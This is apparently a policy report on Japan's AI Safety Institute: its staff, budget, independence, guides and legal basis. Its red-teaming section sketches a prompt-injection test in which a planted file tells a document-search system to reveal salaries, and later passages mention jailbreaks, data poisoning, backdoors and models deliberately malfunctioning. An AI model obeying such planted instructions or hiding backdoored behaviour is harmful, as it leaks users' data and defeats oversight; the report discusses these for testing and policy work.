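The study of testing before release is a step towards a dedicated test facility. The Cabinet Office also lists such a facility and computing power among the aims of the ¥8.8 billion in funding, but it has not said how large a facility or how much computing power the money will buy.

METI has set more exact targets for its part. By the end of March 2027, it expects at least one guide to building and using AI systems, one tool for assessing the risks of the newest systems, three published datasets and one evaluation program. The datasets will contain questions and answers for training and testing AI models. AISI is to use them to build benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI systems. The benchmarks will cover general problems such as bias and information leaks, particular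 fields such as health care and law, and "jailbreaks", which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules. METI also wants AISI to work out how to certify an AI system as safe.

These are mostly products that a company can deliver under a contract, which suits an institute with a lot of money and few people. But the engineers who build a test learn the most about its weaknesses, and if they work for a contractor, AISI loses their knowledge when the contract ends. AISI also needs enough experts of its own to specify the work and to notice when a contractor has done it badly.

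### Why is it hard to hire with one-off money?

The ¥8.8 billion could pay many more people. If each employee cost ¥20 million ($124,000) a year, including salary, insurance and office space, a staff of 60 would cost ¥1.2 billion a year and a staff of 200 would cost ¥4 billion. The money could therefore pay 200 people for just over two years.

IPA would be taking a risk if it hired permanent staff on the basis of one supplementary budget, because permanent employees expect a salary for decades and METI's project schedule ends in March 2027. Fixed-term contracts avoid that risk, but experienced AI engineers can usually find secure and better-paid jobs elsewhere. This is probably one reason AISI asked in January 2026 to move from fixed-term to stable employment.

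The problem has partial solutions. A public agency can generally carry unspent grant money into the next year, so IPA has more time to spend the money than an ordinary government office would. IPA could also bet on further supplementary budgets, as chipmakers did from FY2021 to FY2024. But an engineer considering leaving a permanent job for AISI has as much reason to worry about the next budget as a company planning a chip factory does.

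### How large is AISI supposed to become?

Officials and politicians have set several targets since December 2025, and they don't agree:

| Source of the target | Date | Staff | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| First AI Basic Plan | December 2025 | About double, so roughly 60 | "Immediately" |
| Ruling party's proposal | 19 December 2025 | 60 | As soon as possible |
| Prime Minister Takaichi | 19 December 2025 | 200, as in Britain | None |
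| AISI's slides | 22 January 2026 | 60, then about 100 | None |
| Cabinet Office's draft roadmap | 7 April 2026 | 60, then 100 | FY2026 and FY2028 |
| Draft of the second AI Basic Plan | July 2026 | An increase, with no number | None |

Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025) reported that the draft of the first plan already included the word "immediately". About a week later, Takaichi told the AI Strategy Headquarters to aim for 200 people, on a par with Britain. The ministers for AI and industry were to bring them in from every ministry, companies and universities. On the same day, a committee of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party published an emergency proposal that also took the British institute as its model but asked for only 60 people at first.

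The Cabinet Office's roadmap sets dates for the smaller staff numbers but not for 200. It implies growth of about 20 people a year after FY2026. At that pace, AISI would reach 200 in FY2033, by which time the British institute may well have passed its own target of 300.

AISI Japan said that a staff of about 100 would be comparable to Britain's. This is true only if the comparison is limited to experts, who make up about 90 of the British institute's roughly 200 staff. Nearly all of AISI's 100 people would then have to be experts, but it also needs staff to handle accounts, contracts and relations with a dozen ministries.

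The present total of about 30 staff includes roughly ten people who also hold another post. If the government keeps counting this way, it could reach the target of 60 partly by giving more IPA employees and researchers a second title. The ruling party's proposal also called for full-time staff based at AISI, and the number of those would be a better measure of its capacity.

The draft of the second AI Basic Plan dropped the promise to double the staff. It calls for fundamentally strengthening AISI by recruiting technical experts and improving facilities for evaluating AI. The staff figures of 60 and 100 are therefore based on a draft roadmap, not on the government's main AI plan.

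### Who will fill the new posts?

The quickest way for AISI to grow is to borrow officials. In January it wanted about 25 secondees, including administrative staff from public agencies. In April the Cabinet Office was planning for 13 and was still negotiating with the ministries over them:

| Work | Secondees |
|---|---|
| Running AISI: planning, accounts, contracts, personnel and outside relations | 3 |
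| Cooperation with foreign institutes | 1 |
| Safety guidelines for fields such as health care, robotics, finance and education; data quality; certification | 5 |
| AI security and national security | 3 |
| Surveys of how people use and misuse AI | 1 |

In mid-February 2026, the Cabinet Office began asking ministries to second staff to AISI. It wanted officials at assistant director or section chief level to start between April and July and stay for one to two years. Until then, only three ministries had seconded staff to AISI.

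Secondees know how government works, which should help with the parts of AISI's job that depend on other ministries. A hospital guideline, for example, is more likely to succeed if a health ministry official helped to write it. The ruling party also hopes that secondees will take their knowledge of AI safety back to their ministries, but that means AISI loses them just as they become useful. The plan assigns no secondee mainly to build or run tests of AI models, though the three security posts might include some of that work.

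Even if all 13 arrive, AISI would have about 44 people and would still need about 16 more to reach 60. It is mainly looking for researchers and engineers. Researchers could hold cross-appointments, dividing their working time between AISI and a university, company or research institute. AISI also wants to recruit Japanese experts who live abroad. It has recognised that researchers will be reluctant to come unless working there helps their careers, which in research usually means having the time and freedom to publish.

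The Japan AI Safety Institute (AISI) blamed its recruitment problems on a worldwide shortage of AI experts and on limits linked to civil-service pay. The ruling party wants AISI to be able to pay more than civil servants earn and to set pay more flexibly. In response, the Cabinet Office told METI and IPA to change IPA's pay system and related rules, but did not set a salary level or a deadline.

A separate pay scale could cause resentment inside IPA, where a cybersecurity specialist might earn less than an AISI colleague with similar skills. But AISI competes with companies for the same people. The British institute has attracted professors and former Google and OpenAI employees, which would be difficult on ordinary Japanese public salaries.

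### How does AISI compare with the British and American institutes?

The American centre, until recently called CAISI, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It receives $10 million (¥1.6 billion) a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). That implies a British budget of about $80 million (¥12.9 billion) a year.

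| | AISI | UK AI Security Institute | US centre (CAISSI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | About 30 (March 2026) | About 200, including about 90 experts (September 2025) | About 60 (AISI's figure, March 2026) |
| Staff target | 60 in FY2026, 100 in FY2028 | 300 | 80 (as of 2024) |
| Money | ¥8.8 billion, one-off | About ¥12.9 billion a year | ¥1.6 billion a year |
| Parent body | IPA, a public agency | Science and technology ministry | Commerce Department |

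The Cabinet Office describes AISI's staff and budget as overwhelmingly smaller than those of its British and American counterparts. This is right about the British staff, but the Cabinet Office's own table doesn't support the claim for America. It lists about 30 people at the American centre, almost the same as AISI's 31. That figure dates from 2024, and AISI gives a more recent one for the American centre that is twice as high. Even by that count, AISI has about half as many staff as the American centre.

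The budget comparison is also out of date. The Cabinet Office set AISI's ¥380 million against an American budget of $10 million and a British starting budget of £100 million, which it converted to about ¥20 billion. The comparison left out the ¥8.8 billion, which the Cabinet Office presented four slides later. If AISI spends that sum evenly from January 2026 to March 2027, it will have about ¥7 billion a year, more than four times the American centre's allocation and a little over half of the British institute's.

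AISI is currently shorter of staff than of money. It has about $1.5 million a year per staff member, compared with about $400,000 at the British institute and $170,000 at the American centre. Even with 60 staff, AISI would have nearly twice as much per person as the British institute. These ratios are rough because the headcounts and budgets come from different dates, but that doesn't explain so wide a gap.

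The comparison with the British institute will reverse if the money stops in 2027. To spend as much per head as the British institute, an institute of 100 people would need about ¥6.4 billion ($40 million) every year, and one of 200 would need the full ¥12.9 billion. Both sums far exceed the ¥1.1 billion in the initial FY2026 budget for all AI governance. The British institute's budget also understates its resources, because the institute has priority access to computing power that AISI would probably have to buy.

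Such a body faces risks from leadership turnover as well as from a small budget. The American centre's director lost the job within days of starting in April 2026, the successor resigned after a few months, and the centre has had only an acting head since.

### Can an agency that invests in chipmakers house an independent evaluator?

IPA, which houses AISI, has bought ¥250 billion of shares in Rapidus, although the government calls AISI a neutral third party. Rapidus hopes to make AI chips, so IPA's stake should gain value if companies and governments adopt AI quickly. A damaging safety finding could slow adoption. IPA can also guarantee the debts of companies that run AI data centres, and those companies may host or train the models that AISI tests. About a third of AISI's staff have a second post, many of them at IPA, so they also answer to managers with other priorities.

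The conflict of interest is weaker in practice than it looks. AISI examines AI systems, while Rapidus makes chips, not AI models, so a critical report on a model would hardly change the value of a chip factory that has yet to start production. IPA also has little freedom as an investor, because METI makes the main decisions. Nothing suggests that IPA's managers earn more if Rapidus does well. AISI also benefits from IPA's long experience in cybersecurity, which would take years to build elsewhere.

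Other countries have not separated these roles either. The UK AI Security Institute is a directorate of the ministry that promotes science and technology. The American centre belongs to the Commerce Department, which took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel in 2025. Any objection to Japan's institute based on government ownership of a chipmaker would therefore also apply to the American centre.

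METI's position is a more serious problem than IPA's shares. The ministry chose the SoftBank group that may receive up to ¥1 trillion for a Japanese AI model, and AISI is an obvious candidate to test that model. A finding that the model is unsafe would embarrass METI, which passes on AISI's money and supervises its host. METI also expects its AISI project to raise private investment in AI, which gives AISI a reason to prefer reassuring results. As METI would argue, lenient tests would discourage investment over several years because companies would stop trusting them. But AISI's funding currently depends on a decision every year.

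Moving AISI out of IPA would do little for its independence if METI still controlled its money. The Cabinet Office would be a somewhat more distant supervisor, but it is also responsible for making Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. A regular budget would probably help more than the move. So would rules that keep anyone who works on IPA's investments out of AISI's evaluations, and a duty to publish results even when a state-funded model does badly.

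The duty to publish matters because an evaluator can face political pressure wherever it is housed. The American centre is formally an independent division of its department, but former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre had already stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August 2026 members of Congress began asking why.

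## What can the AI Safety Institute do with these resources?

AISI can show companies how to test their own AI systems and gives them free software to do it. By October 2026 it had also begun to test other developers' models for hacking ability, although the Cabinet Office had reported in April that AISI could not itself evaluate AI. The results cover models that were already public, and AISI has yet to show that it can examine a powerful model before release.

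### Guides that companies may follow

AISI published its two main guides in 2024 and revised both in March 2025. The first describes ten aspects of an AI system that a developer should evaluate. Under data quality, for example, a company checks whether it tracks where its data came from. Under verifiability, it checks whether it has written a system card, a document that explains how the system works and how it was tested. The revision added test items for systems that handle images or sound as well as text.

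The second guide covers red teaming, or testing a system by attacking it. AISI explains who should do this and when, how to plan the attacks, and how to fix the problems found. For the revised version, AISI attacked a prototype that searches a set of documents and passes the results to a language model, which writes the answer. It then published the paperwork from this test, from the first risk scenario to the final report, according to Akinai (2026) in *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合 2日間で30人、韓国側はマルチモーダル・レッドチーミングを紹介*.

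Suppose a manufacturer has a similar system that answers employees' questions from internal files. It could use the guide like this:

1. The company picks a team of attackers, including people who know the system, and schedules the test before launch.
2. The team writes a risk scenario, such as an ordinary employee obtaining other people's salaries.
3. It turns the scenario into attacks. One tester asks for the salaries in roundabout ways. Another plants a file with a hidden instruction telling the model to reveal them.
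4. The team runs the attacks and records which ones work.
5. In its final report it recommends repairs. The company might, for instance, limit each search to files that the employee already has permission to open, and then repeat the attacks.

AISI also publishes a catalogue of known attacks to give testers ideas. In May 2026 its director, Akiko Murakami, presented a diagram that matches 11 types of attack to the parts of an AI system they target. These include data poisoning, in which an attacker slips bad examples into the training data, and "sponge attacks", which make the system waste computing power.

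AISI's data-quality guidebook, last updated in December 2025, covers an earlier stage of the work: how an organisation can keep its data good enough for AI over time. This matters because a model trained on wrong data tends to give wrong answers. In its guidelines, the government also asks developers to check that training data contains no personal data, trade secrets or copyrighted material that they have no right to use.

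Japan promotes AI safety mainly through guidelines rather than binding rules, as Japan AISI's *Factsheet of AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) explains. AISI's guides are voluntary, so their effect depends on how many companies choose to use them. AISI has compared Japan's general AI guidelines for business with the American risk-management framework and found no major differences in how they use the main terms. A company that follows one should find the other familiar, which is one reason to use the guides.

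### A free testing tool

Many companies lack the expertise to turn a guide into tests, so in September 2025 AISI released the AI Safety Evaluation Environment, a free program, along with its source code and test data. NEC and other contractors built it, according to the Cabinet Office of Japan.

The program combines two kinds of evaluation. The automated part sends test questions to a language model and scores the answers, for instance for harmful content. For this part, AISI planned to reuse existing software, such as the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect, and concentrate on writing tests that match its own guides. The other part is a set of questions for people to answer, such as whether the company has a system card.

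The tool is more useful for finding faults than for proving that a system is safe. The test questions are public, so a developer can train a model to pass them, even by accident if the questions end up in its training data. The company itself provides the answers about documents and procedures.

About ten companies joined a task force in October 2025 to tell AISI what they needed from the tool. Japan AISI's *AI Safety Evaluation Environment Task Force Study Report (FY2025 Edition) Summary* (2026) lists damage to a developer's reputation among the risks, along with harm to users and society. The risk to its reputation is probably the more persuasive reason for a company to test when it has no legal duty to do so.

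### Working groups on healthcare and robotics

A hospital can't use a general test to find out which wrong answers would endanger a patient. In March 2025 AISI set up working groups in which experts, mostly from companies, choose a practical use of AI, try out ways of evaluating it and write guidance for their field. AISI supplies its guides and tools and organises the work, while ministries and national research institutes observe.

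More than 30 organisations took part in the first year. One group covered healthcare and another robotics, while two worked across all fields, on data quality and on how to check that a product meets a standard. In October 2026 AISI added groups for education and "geo AI", which uses geographic data, bringing the total to six. The risks it lists for schools include emotional dependence on AI and "metacognitive laziness", roughly the habit of leaving one's thinking to a machine.

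The arrangement gives a small institute access to expertise it could never hire. But companies that sell AI are helping to set the standards for judging it, and they may set them too low.

### Joint tests with other institutes

AISI belongs to an international network of ten members, including the American, British and EU bodies. In the network's joint exercises, several institutes test the same model and compare their results. If the results differ, the cause may be the test method rather than the model. The Cabinet Office credits AISI with leading the network's work on joint testing.

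The second exercise covered testing across languages, which matters for Japan because a model may refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in Japanese. The scoring software may also make more mistakes in some languages than in others. The members published reports on the second and third exercises in the summer of 2025. In February 2026 they agreed on a statement about evaluation. According to the Japan AI Safety Institute, one point of consensus was that every test needs a clear purpose. This is a modest result for more than a year of meetings, but it matters because a score is hard to interpret unless the testers have decided what it should measure.

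AISI has also taken part in red-teaming contests in Singapore, and in January 2026 it invited Japanese security companies to join. In October it held its first technical workshop with its South Korean counterpart. The 30 participants discussed how to test models in different languages and cultures, and the Korean side presented its work on attacking models that handle more than text. According to Akinai, the two institutes announced no joint project.

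### The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI

AISI signed a memorandum of cooperation with the American AI developer Anthropic on 29 October 2025, the day the company's chief executive visited Prime Minister Takaichi. The Cabinet Office lists three main areas of cooperation:

- sharing information and good practice on evaluating models;
- developing tools and benchmarks that measure what models can do and what risks they pose;
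- exchanging views on trends in AI and on future technology.

The list doesn't include access to unreleased models. According to the Cabinet Office, the American centre has agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that provide for tests before release. AISI's memorandum gives it a basis for requesting the same, and the ruling party wants developers around the world to commission such tests from AISI.

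AISI signed a memorandum with OpenAI in May 2026. The institute's published list of international activities up to mid-October, which Akinai reproduces, includes both memoranda but no test of an unreleased model.

### What the Cabinet Office found in early 2026

On 7 April 2026 the Cabinet Office of Japan presented a blunt assessment of AISI to officials from other ministries. It made four main criticisms:

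- AISI did not have the researchers or equipment to build its own evaluation tools or test AI itself. Its foreign counterparts had dedicated test facilities and computing power, and examined the most advanced models before release.
- Japan's national research institutes knew a good deal about AI safety, but AISI did not direct their work. It only used their results.
- AISI did no analysis of whether a model might malfunction on purpose, steer its users' political or other beliefs, or contain a backdoor. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off.
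- As a result, AISI only produced guides for companies.

The Cabinet Office gave two examples of AISI putting its name on other people's work. One was a dataset for improving the safety of Japanese-language models, which the National Institute of Informatics made and AISI supplied to other countries as its own. The other was the testing tool that NEC and others built.

AISI also ran the working groups and took part in the joint tests, so the claim that it only produced guides is too harsh. The Cabinet Office mentions both activities elsewhere in the same document. It is normal for a public body to publish software that a contractor wrote. The more serious problem is that AISI had few people who could have written it.

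### Is a hub enough?

AISI describes itself as a hub that collects knowledge from industry and universities and brings organisations together. Distributing another institute's dataset fits that role. Its staff of about 30 would waste effort by repeating research that larger institutes already do well.

The National Institute of Informatics contributes work on Japanese-language models and data, and AIST contributes work on technical standards and robots that work with people. AISI also wants to test new evaluation techniques with NICT, the communications research institute. Some people link the organisations, such as Satoshi Sekine, who works for both AISI and the National Institute of Informatics.

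But AISI has little power to steer this work. Its partnership agreements provide for joint research, advice and information sharing, and each institute answers to its own ministry. If none of them studies backdoors, AISI can suggest that one do so but can't require it. During the Cabinet Office's review, one participant asked for a regular forum where the partners could speak frankly, which suggests that they were not even exchanging views well. The Cabinet Office now plans to map what each institute does, look for gaps in AISI's own work and change the agreements if necessary.

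The Cabinet Office blames AISI's weaknesses on a lack of staff and money. This shortage explains most of the first criticism but less of the others. More money would not by itself give AISI authority over the national institutes, and work on national security requires people who are allowed to handle secret information. The Cabinet Office wants to use Japan's security clearance system for this.

Britain and America are building their governments' own ability to test AI, while Singapore, Canada and South Korea rely more on open-source tools and outside researchers. Japan wants to combine the two approaches, with companies and universities helping to build the tests and the government running them. The plan suits AISI's connections, but it still requires staff who can run the tests and explain unexpected results.

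### What AISI is building in 2026

The largest project is JAI-Trust, a set of Japanese benchmarks for the safety and security of generative AI. It grew out of a 2025 symposium where AI developers and researchers agreed that they needed shared tests. About 60 people attended the first meeting that autumn. In *JAI-Trust*, Sekine (2026) argues that no single organisation should set the standard, and that developers will find it difficult to grade their own models or will not do so honestly.

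Under the original plan, participants work unpaid and AISI pays for data and tools from FY2026. Sekine (2025), in *「生成AIの安全性ベンチマークを All Japan/One Teamで構築するプロジェクト」 ご紹介とお誘い*, proposed publishing the training examples but keeping the test questions secret inside a shared platform. This would prevent developers from training their models on the test questions, as they can with AISI's existing tool. That protection matters more when some of the volunteers work for those developers.

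Nearly 500 people attended a presentation of the project in May 2026, in person or online. Eight groups described their work on subjects including bias, false information, leaks and AI agents. METI's January plan also covers robots and models that handle images or sound, but none of the eight groups was dedicated to either.

The benchmarks are one of several functions that the Cabinet Office wants AISI to have by FY2028:

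| Function | Plan | Output by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Main construction from April 2026 to March 2027 | Designs and first results presented in May |
| Testing models for misuse | Test environment in FY2026, evaluations by FY2028 | Two published evaluations of hacking ability |
| Incident sharing | Joint response by government and companies to serious AI incidents | Guide to incident response, published in January |
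| Guidance for particular fields | More industries and newer kinds of AI | Education and geo AI added in October |
| Standards and certification | A Japanese proposal for an international standard, then a certification scheme | Drafts of two Japanese standards, by March |

The planned misuse tests will check whether a model helps people make chemical or biological weapons, produce deepfakes or infringe copyright. AISI plans to start with language models and move on to agents and robots, including new products from the companies it has memoranda with. It will also give technical support to investigations under the AI Promotion Act.

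AISI is to collect reports of AI failures and attacks, including foreign cases that existing channels miss, and pass them to the cybersecurity office, the National Security Secretariat and the ministries concerned. The Cabinet Office is particularly interested in AI used in power grids and transport, where a failure could affect many people. Companies may hesitate to report embarrassing failures, so AISI will probably have to promise confidentiality or offer useful warnings in return. The guide AISI published in January is mainly about limiting the damage from incidents, on the assumption that they will happen.

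### AISI's first tests of hacking ability

Two evaluations published by the end of October 2026 are the clearest sign that AISI's abilities have grown. Both measured how well AI models develop exploits, which are programs that take advantage of security flaws. The Cabinet Office had warned about AI-driven attacks in April, citing Anthropic's report of a 2025 spying campaign in which people did only 10–20% of the work.

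In the first evaluation, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored an average of 2.80 out of 16 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 5.22. AISI called the ability of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, "limited". On 30 October it published an evaluation of the newer GLM-5.3, whose attack-code capability was more than twice its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

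If AISI used the same scale and the predecessor was GLM-5.2, the new model scored above 5.6, which would put it ahead of Claude Opus 4.8. The description "limited" may therefore have held for only one generation of the model, which is a good argument for repeating such tests with every major release. Users can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, and its developer can't recall downloaded copies.

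The two evaluations make the Cabinet Office's first criticism partly out of date. They don't address its criticism about backdoors, because a hacking test measures what a model does when asked and can miss a backdoor that only a specific input triggers. AISI could search GLM-5.3 for backdoors without the developer's help, since the model's weights are public, but it would need specialists, and even a careful search can miss something.

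## What did the AI Promotion Act and the AI Strategy Headquarters change?

The AI Promotion Act put the prime minister in charge of AI policy across the government, but it gave AISI no powers or money. The Diet passed it on 28 May 2025, a month after the amendments that let the government borrow for chips until FY2030. Those amendments came with bonds, an account and a public investor. The AI Promotion Act, by contrast, consists mainly of principles, a duty to write a plan, and a power to investigate, with no penalty for companies that ignore it. In November 2026, the government outlined a bill that would introduce penalties and widen AISI's role.

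### What the Act requires

The Cabinet Office gives two reasons for the Act: Japan lags in developing and using AI, and many people worry about the risks. The Act took full effect on 1 September 2025. An early government summary of the bill set out four principles:

- Japan should keep the ability to develop AI itself and make its AI industry more competitive.
- The government should promote AI in a planned way, from basic research to everyday use.
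- AI research and use should be transparent and appropriate.
- Japan should work with other countries and take a leading role.

The bill had separate articles on the duties of the state, local governments, research bodies, businesses that use AI, and the public, according to the Cabinet Office's notes of January 2025. These duties are light. Article 7, for instance, calls on businesses to cooperate with national and local AI policies, but there is no penalty for refusing, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026). The government also wrote guidelines in line with the Hiroshima AI Process in December 2025, as the Act requires.

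The state's main tool is Article 16, which has the government gather information on AI trends and analyse cases where someone has infringed people's rights by using AI for an improper purpose or in an inappropriate way. It can then give companies guidance, advice and information, or take "other necessary measures".

Suppose an app makes it easy to create fake sexual images of real people. Officials could ask the developer how the app works, study the harm and advise the developer to block requests for such images. If the developer ignored them, they could not use Article 16 to force an answer or a change. They would have to use other laws, such as those on defamation or privacy.

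The government chose this approach deliberately. In early 2025, after consulting 15 researchers, companies and others, its expert panel and a study group on AI rules (AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会) recommended stronger central coordination, a national plan, and state investigations followed by guidance. They wanted existing laws to cover AI in regulated industries. They also advised the government to keep reviewing the rules as new risks appeared, and the Act has a clause for such reviews.

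*Post Election Japan*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes Japan's approach as promoting AI use first and shaping behaviour through government use, guidance and the ability to evaluate safety. It notes that AISI is not a regulator and cannot issue fines or approvals. A government that relies on advice needs to find problems early and explain them convincingly, so this approach makes good evaluation more important. Yet the Act does not name AISI or guarantee it a budget.

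The Act indirectly gives AISI some work. Japan's Cabinet Office wants it to provide technical support for Article 16 investigations, including those into deepfakes, intellectual property infringement, and biased systems in education or hiring.

### Does the Headquarters control the money?

The prime minister leads the AI Strategy Headquarters, and every cabinet minister is a member. It prepares the AI Basic Plan and coordinates the ministries' AI measures and budgets. It does not control those budgets, since each ministry still requests its own money from the Ministry of Finance. Its influence comes from the prime minister, who can give ministers instructions in front of the whole cabinet.

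The Headquarters held its fifth meeting in July 2026, ten months after the Act took full effect. An expert panel does the more detailed work. AISI's director, Akiko Murakami, attended the panel's first meeting in September 2025 as a member, alongside executives from Sony, NEC, Sakana AI and Sakura Internet, according to the minutes. AISI can therefore contribute to AI policy, but a seat on an advisory panel gives it no authority over budgets.

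The Headquarters does collect the ministries' AI spending in one place. Its table for the FY2025 supplementary budget uses the same four headings as the AI Basic Plan:

| Purpose | FY2025 supplementary budget | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Creating AI | ¥360.5 billion ($2.2 billion) | AI for science, supercomputing, undersea cables |
| Using AI | ¥50.2 billion ($312 million) | AI for civil servants, farms and police |
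| Making AI trustworthy | ¥24.0 billion ($149 million) | AISI, research on transparent AI, tools against disinformation |
| Adapting to an AI society | ¥3.3 billion ($21 million) | Retraining, trials in schools |
| **Total** | **¥438.0 billion ($2.7 billion)** | |

The total was 2.6 times the ¥165.3 billion in the previous supplementary budget. The new Headquarters may have contributed to the increase, but Takaichi had also just become prime minister and was preparing a large economic package, so it is hard to tell how much of it the Act caused.

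The table lists AISI's expansion under a ¥34.1 billion Cabinet Office item, along with projects such as safety tests for self-driving cars and AI robots for shipbuilding, and doesn't show the institute's ¥8.8 billion separately. If the whole ¥8.8 billion counts as spending on trustworthy AI, AISI received more than a third of that category.

These AI totals exclude most of the chip money. The FY2024 supplementary budget included ¥1,463.0 billion for the framework, but the Headquarters counts only ¥165.3 billion of AI measures in that budget across all ministries. Even if all of that came from the framework, it would be 11% of the framework's money in that budget.

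The AI budget for FY2026 includes more of the framework's money, but only because it covers the domestic AI model. The rest of the budget, about ¥115 billion, is too small to include the ¥150 billion for Rapidus shares or the ¥673.8 billion for chip and AI research.

The Headquarters doesn't distribute the money it lists. For the chip projects, METI chooses the recipients and pays them through NEDO and IPA. The ministers who make the chip decisions sit in the Headquarters, so it could discuss whether safety work is keeping up with industrial support, but it has no power to move money between the two.

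### What did the government promise in December 2025?

On 19 December 2025 Takaichi gave the Headquarters six instructions. Under these, AISI was to grow to 200 people. The government would also invest more than ¥1 trillion ($6.2 billion) in AI-related measures as a whole "for the time being", and add tax breaks for investment and research.

Takaichi did not specify an amount for AISI. The cabinet had already included AISI's ¥8.8 billion in the November economic package, so the higher staff target came with no new money. The other instructions covered a domestic AI model for robots, AI services for social problems, an international AI summit in Japan, and a generative AI system for more than 100,000 government employees.

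Takaichi did not say which years or budgets the ¥1 trillion would come from. The Cabinet Office counts ¥941 billion for AI measures in the FY2025 supplementary budget and the draft FY2026 budget, so the government could get close to the figure with money it had largely planned. The grant of up to ¥1 trillion for the SoftBank group's model would also come close on its own, so adding the two figures could count the same money twice.

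The government adopted the first AI Basic Plan on 23 December. Its goal is to make Japan the easiest country in which to develop and use AI. An earlier outline had four policy sections, on using AI more widely, strengthening development, leading on governance, and adapting society to AI. Hogan Lovells describes the final plan as a strategy for putting AI into use rather than a set of regulations.

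AISI's role in that plan is to build trust. The Cabinet Office's April 2026 draft proposes that the institute have the information and technology needed to provide trustworthy AI, and so help Japan become the easiest country for AI. This gives AISI a good argument for funding, because hospitals and banks may avoid AI they cannot check, but it also adds to the pressure for reassuring results.

### What does the second plan add?

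The Headquarters approved the draft of a second AI Basic Plan on 10 July 2026, less than seven months after the first. Takaichi had asked for a fuller version with investment targets and a roadmap by the summer.

The draft concentrates on two kinds of AI. "Vertical AI" means systems built for a particular field, such as medicine, and "physical AI" controls robots and other machines. In her speech, published by the Prime Minister's Office, Takaichi said the government would write strategies for three groups of fields and pay for them partly from the investment allocation in the Growth Strategy:

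- industries where AI could make Japan more competitive, such as robotics;
- work affected by labour shortages;
- strategic fields, such as defence and cybersecurity.

METI's minister, Ryosei Akazawa, is to create a domestic base for developing physical AI, support research and mass production of robots, help companies buy them, and set up an international centre for AI robotics.

Takaichi promised to strengthen AISI's functions and organisation, but gave no staff or funding figures. She also announced a review of the AI Promotion Act so that the government could evaluate high-performance AI. That could eventually matter more to AISI than another staff target, because companies would have a legal reason to cooperate.

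In *人工知能基本計画（素案）に関する意見* (2026), the Japan Association of New Economy, a business group, complained that the June consultation on the plan had lasted less than a week and asked the government to allow about a month. It had made a similar complaint about the government's AI guidelines. A short consultation favours large organisations that already know what the government is planning and makes detailed criticism from outside experts less likely.

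In October the government created another body, the AI and Digital Reform Council, under the chief cabinet secretary. At the council's first meeting, on 22 October, ministers were given until the end of the year to produce a vision of AI in 2030, principles for reforming regulation and an action plan for using AI, 日本時事新聞 reported. They were also instructed to review the Act and strengthen AISI, but without a deadline.

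The minister responsible for AISI also keeps changing. Minoru Kiuchi was the minister for AI strategy in September 2025, Kimi Onoda in December and Toshiharu Furukawa by October 2026. Akazawa was the industry minister when both the December and October instructions were issued. A new minister can bring fresh attention to AISI, but changing a law or securing a regular budget usually takes a long time, and each successor has to learn the details again.

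### Should the Cabinet Office share supervision?

The ruling Liberal Democratic Party proposed in December 2025 that the Cabinet Office jointly supervise AISI's work. The party wanted the Cabinet Office and METI each to give AISI a steady operating grant so it could hire full-time staff and carry out its new tasks.

If the Cabinet Office shared supervision of IPA, funding like the ¥8.8 billion would no longer have to go through METI. Japanese law assigns each public agency its supervising minister, and IPA's rules are in the 1970 law on information processing. The Diet would therefore have to change the law first, because an ordinary agreement between the Cabinet Office and METI would not be enough.

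In early 2026 the Cabinet Office listed the change among its medium- and long-term tasks. In April it said it needed to study joint supervision and stable funding by around the end of spring. The government does not appear to have decided on either. The outline of the new AI bill mentions a wider role for AISI, but not a new supervisor or a regular grant.

Joint supervision would give AISI a second ministry to argue for its budget, one whose main job in AI is government-wide policy. The Digital Agency already shares oversight of AISI with METI, so the arrangement would not be entirely new. But each ministry could leave the funding to the other, and AISI already complains that its layers of governance slow it down. The grant would probably help more than the new supervisor, and the government could provide a grant through METI without changing the law.

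### Why is the government rewriting the Act?

Some companies refused to cooperate with Article 16 investigations, according to a working group that the government set up in October 2026. Its papers don't name the companies or the investigations, so it is unclear how serious the refusals were. Still, the refusals show that the government cannot always get information by asking for it.

At the group's first meeting, on 28 October, members raised two other gaps in the law. Article 16 applies only after someone's rights have been infringed, which is too late if the danger is a large cyberattack. Existing industry-specific laws apply mostly when a company uses AI, so they barely cover a model that its developer is still building or testing. One member thought it might be time to make some disclosure compulsory.

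The working group has seven members: three professors, two lawyers, the head of an AI company and a representative of the business federation Keidanren. George Shishido, a law professor at the University of Tokyo, chairs the group, which reports to the Headquarters' expert panel. In a paper for the AI and Digital Reform Council, Shishido argued that the government needs to actively collect information and receive reports from developers, in case self-improving AI systems destabilise society.

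On 11 November the group heard from six companies, and the published papers show where some of them disagree:

- **Anthropic Japan** said voluntary measures were not enough. It supported binding rules for developers of the most advanced models, including incident reports and a risk report every six months. It wanted one evaluation and one report to count in several countries.
- **Google** warned against rigid rules and duties that apply before a model's release. It wanted companies to report only incidents that had caused serious harm in Japan.
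- **SB Intuitions**, a Japanese developer, wanted the government to collect only the information it needs, and to apply the rules to foreign companies as well.

The details matter to the companies. A rule limited to the most advanced models would exempt most Japanese developers. Allowing a single report for several countries would save the large American companies money. Requiring reports only of actual harm would cost companies less, but the government would not learn about near misses.

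### What would the new bill do?

The working group circulated its outline on 18 November. 日本時事新聞 lists five items the group wants to put into law. The outline does not specify how far AISI's role should grow, so the last column gives the work each item would probably create.

| Item in the outline | What it would mean | Likely work for AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Safety duty | Providers of high-performance AI must take measures against serious risks | Test whether the measures work |
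| Reporting duty | Providers report serious harm and answer the government's requests for information | Analyse incidents and technical records |
| Recommendations and orders | The government tells a provider to improve its safety measures, then can order it to | Supply technical evidence |
| Penalties | The government can punish providers that defy reporting duties or orders | Document tests well enough to withstand a challenge |
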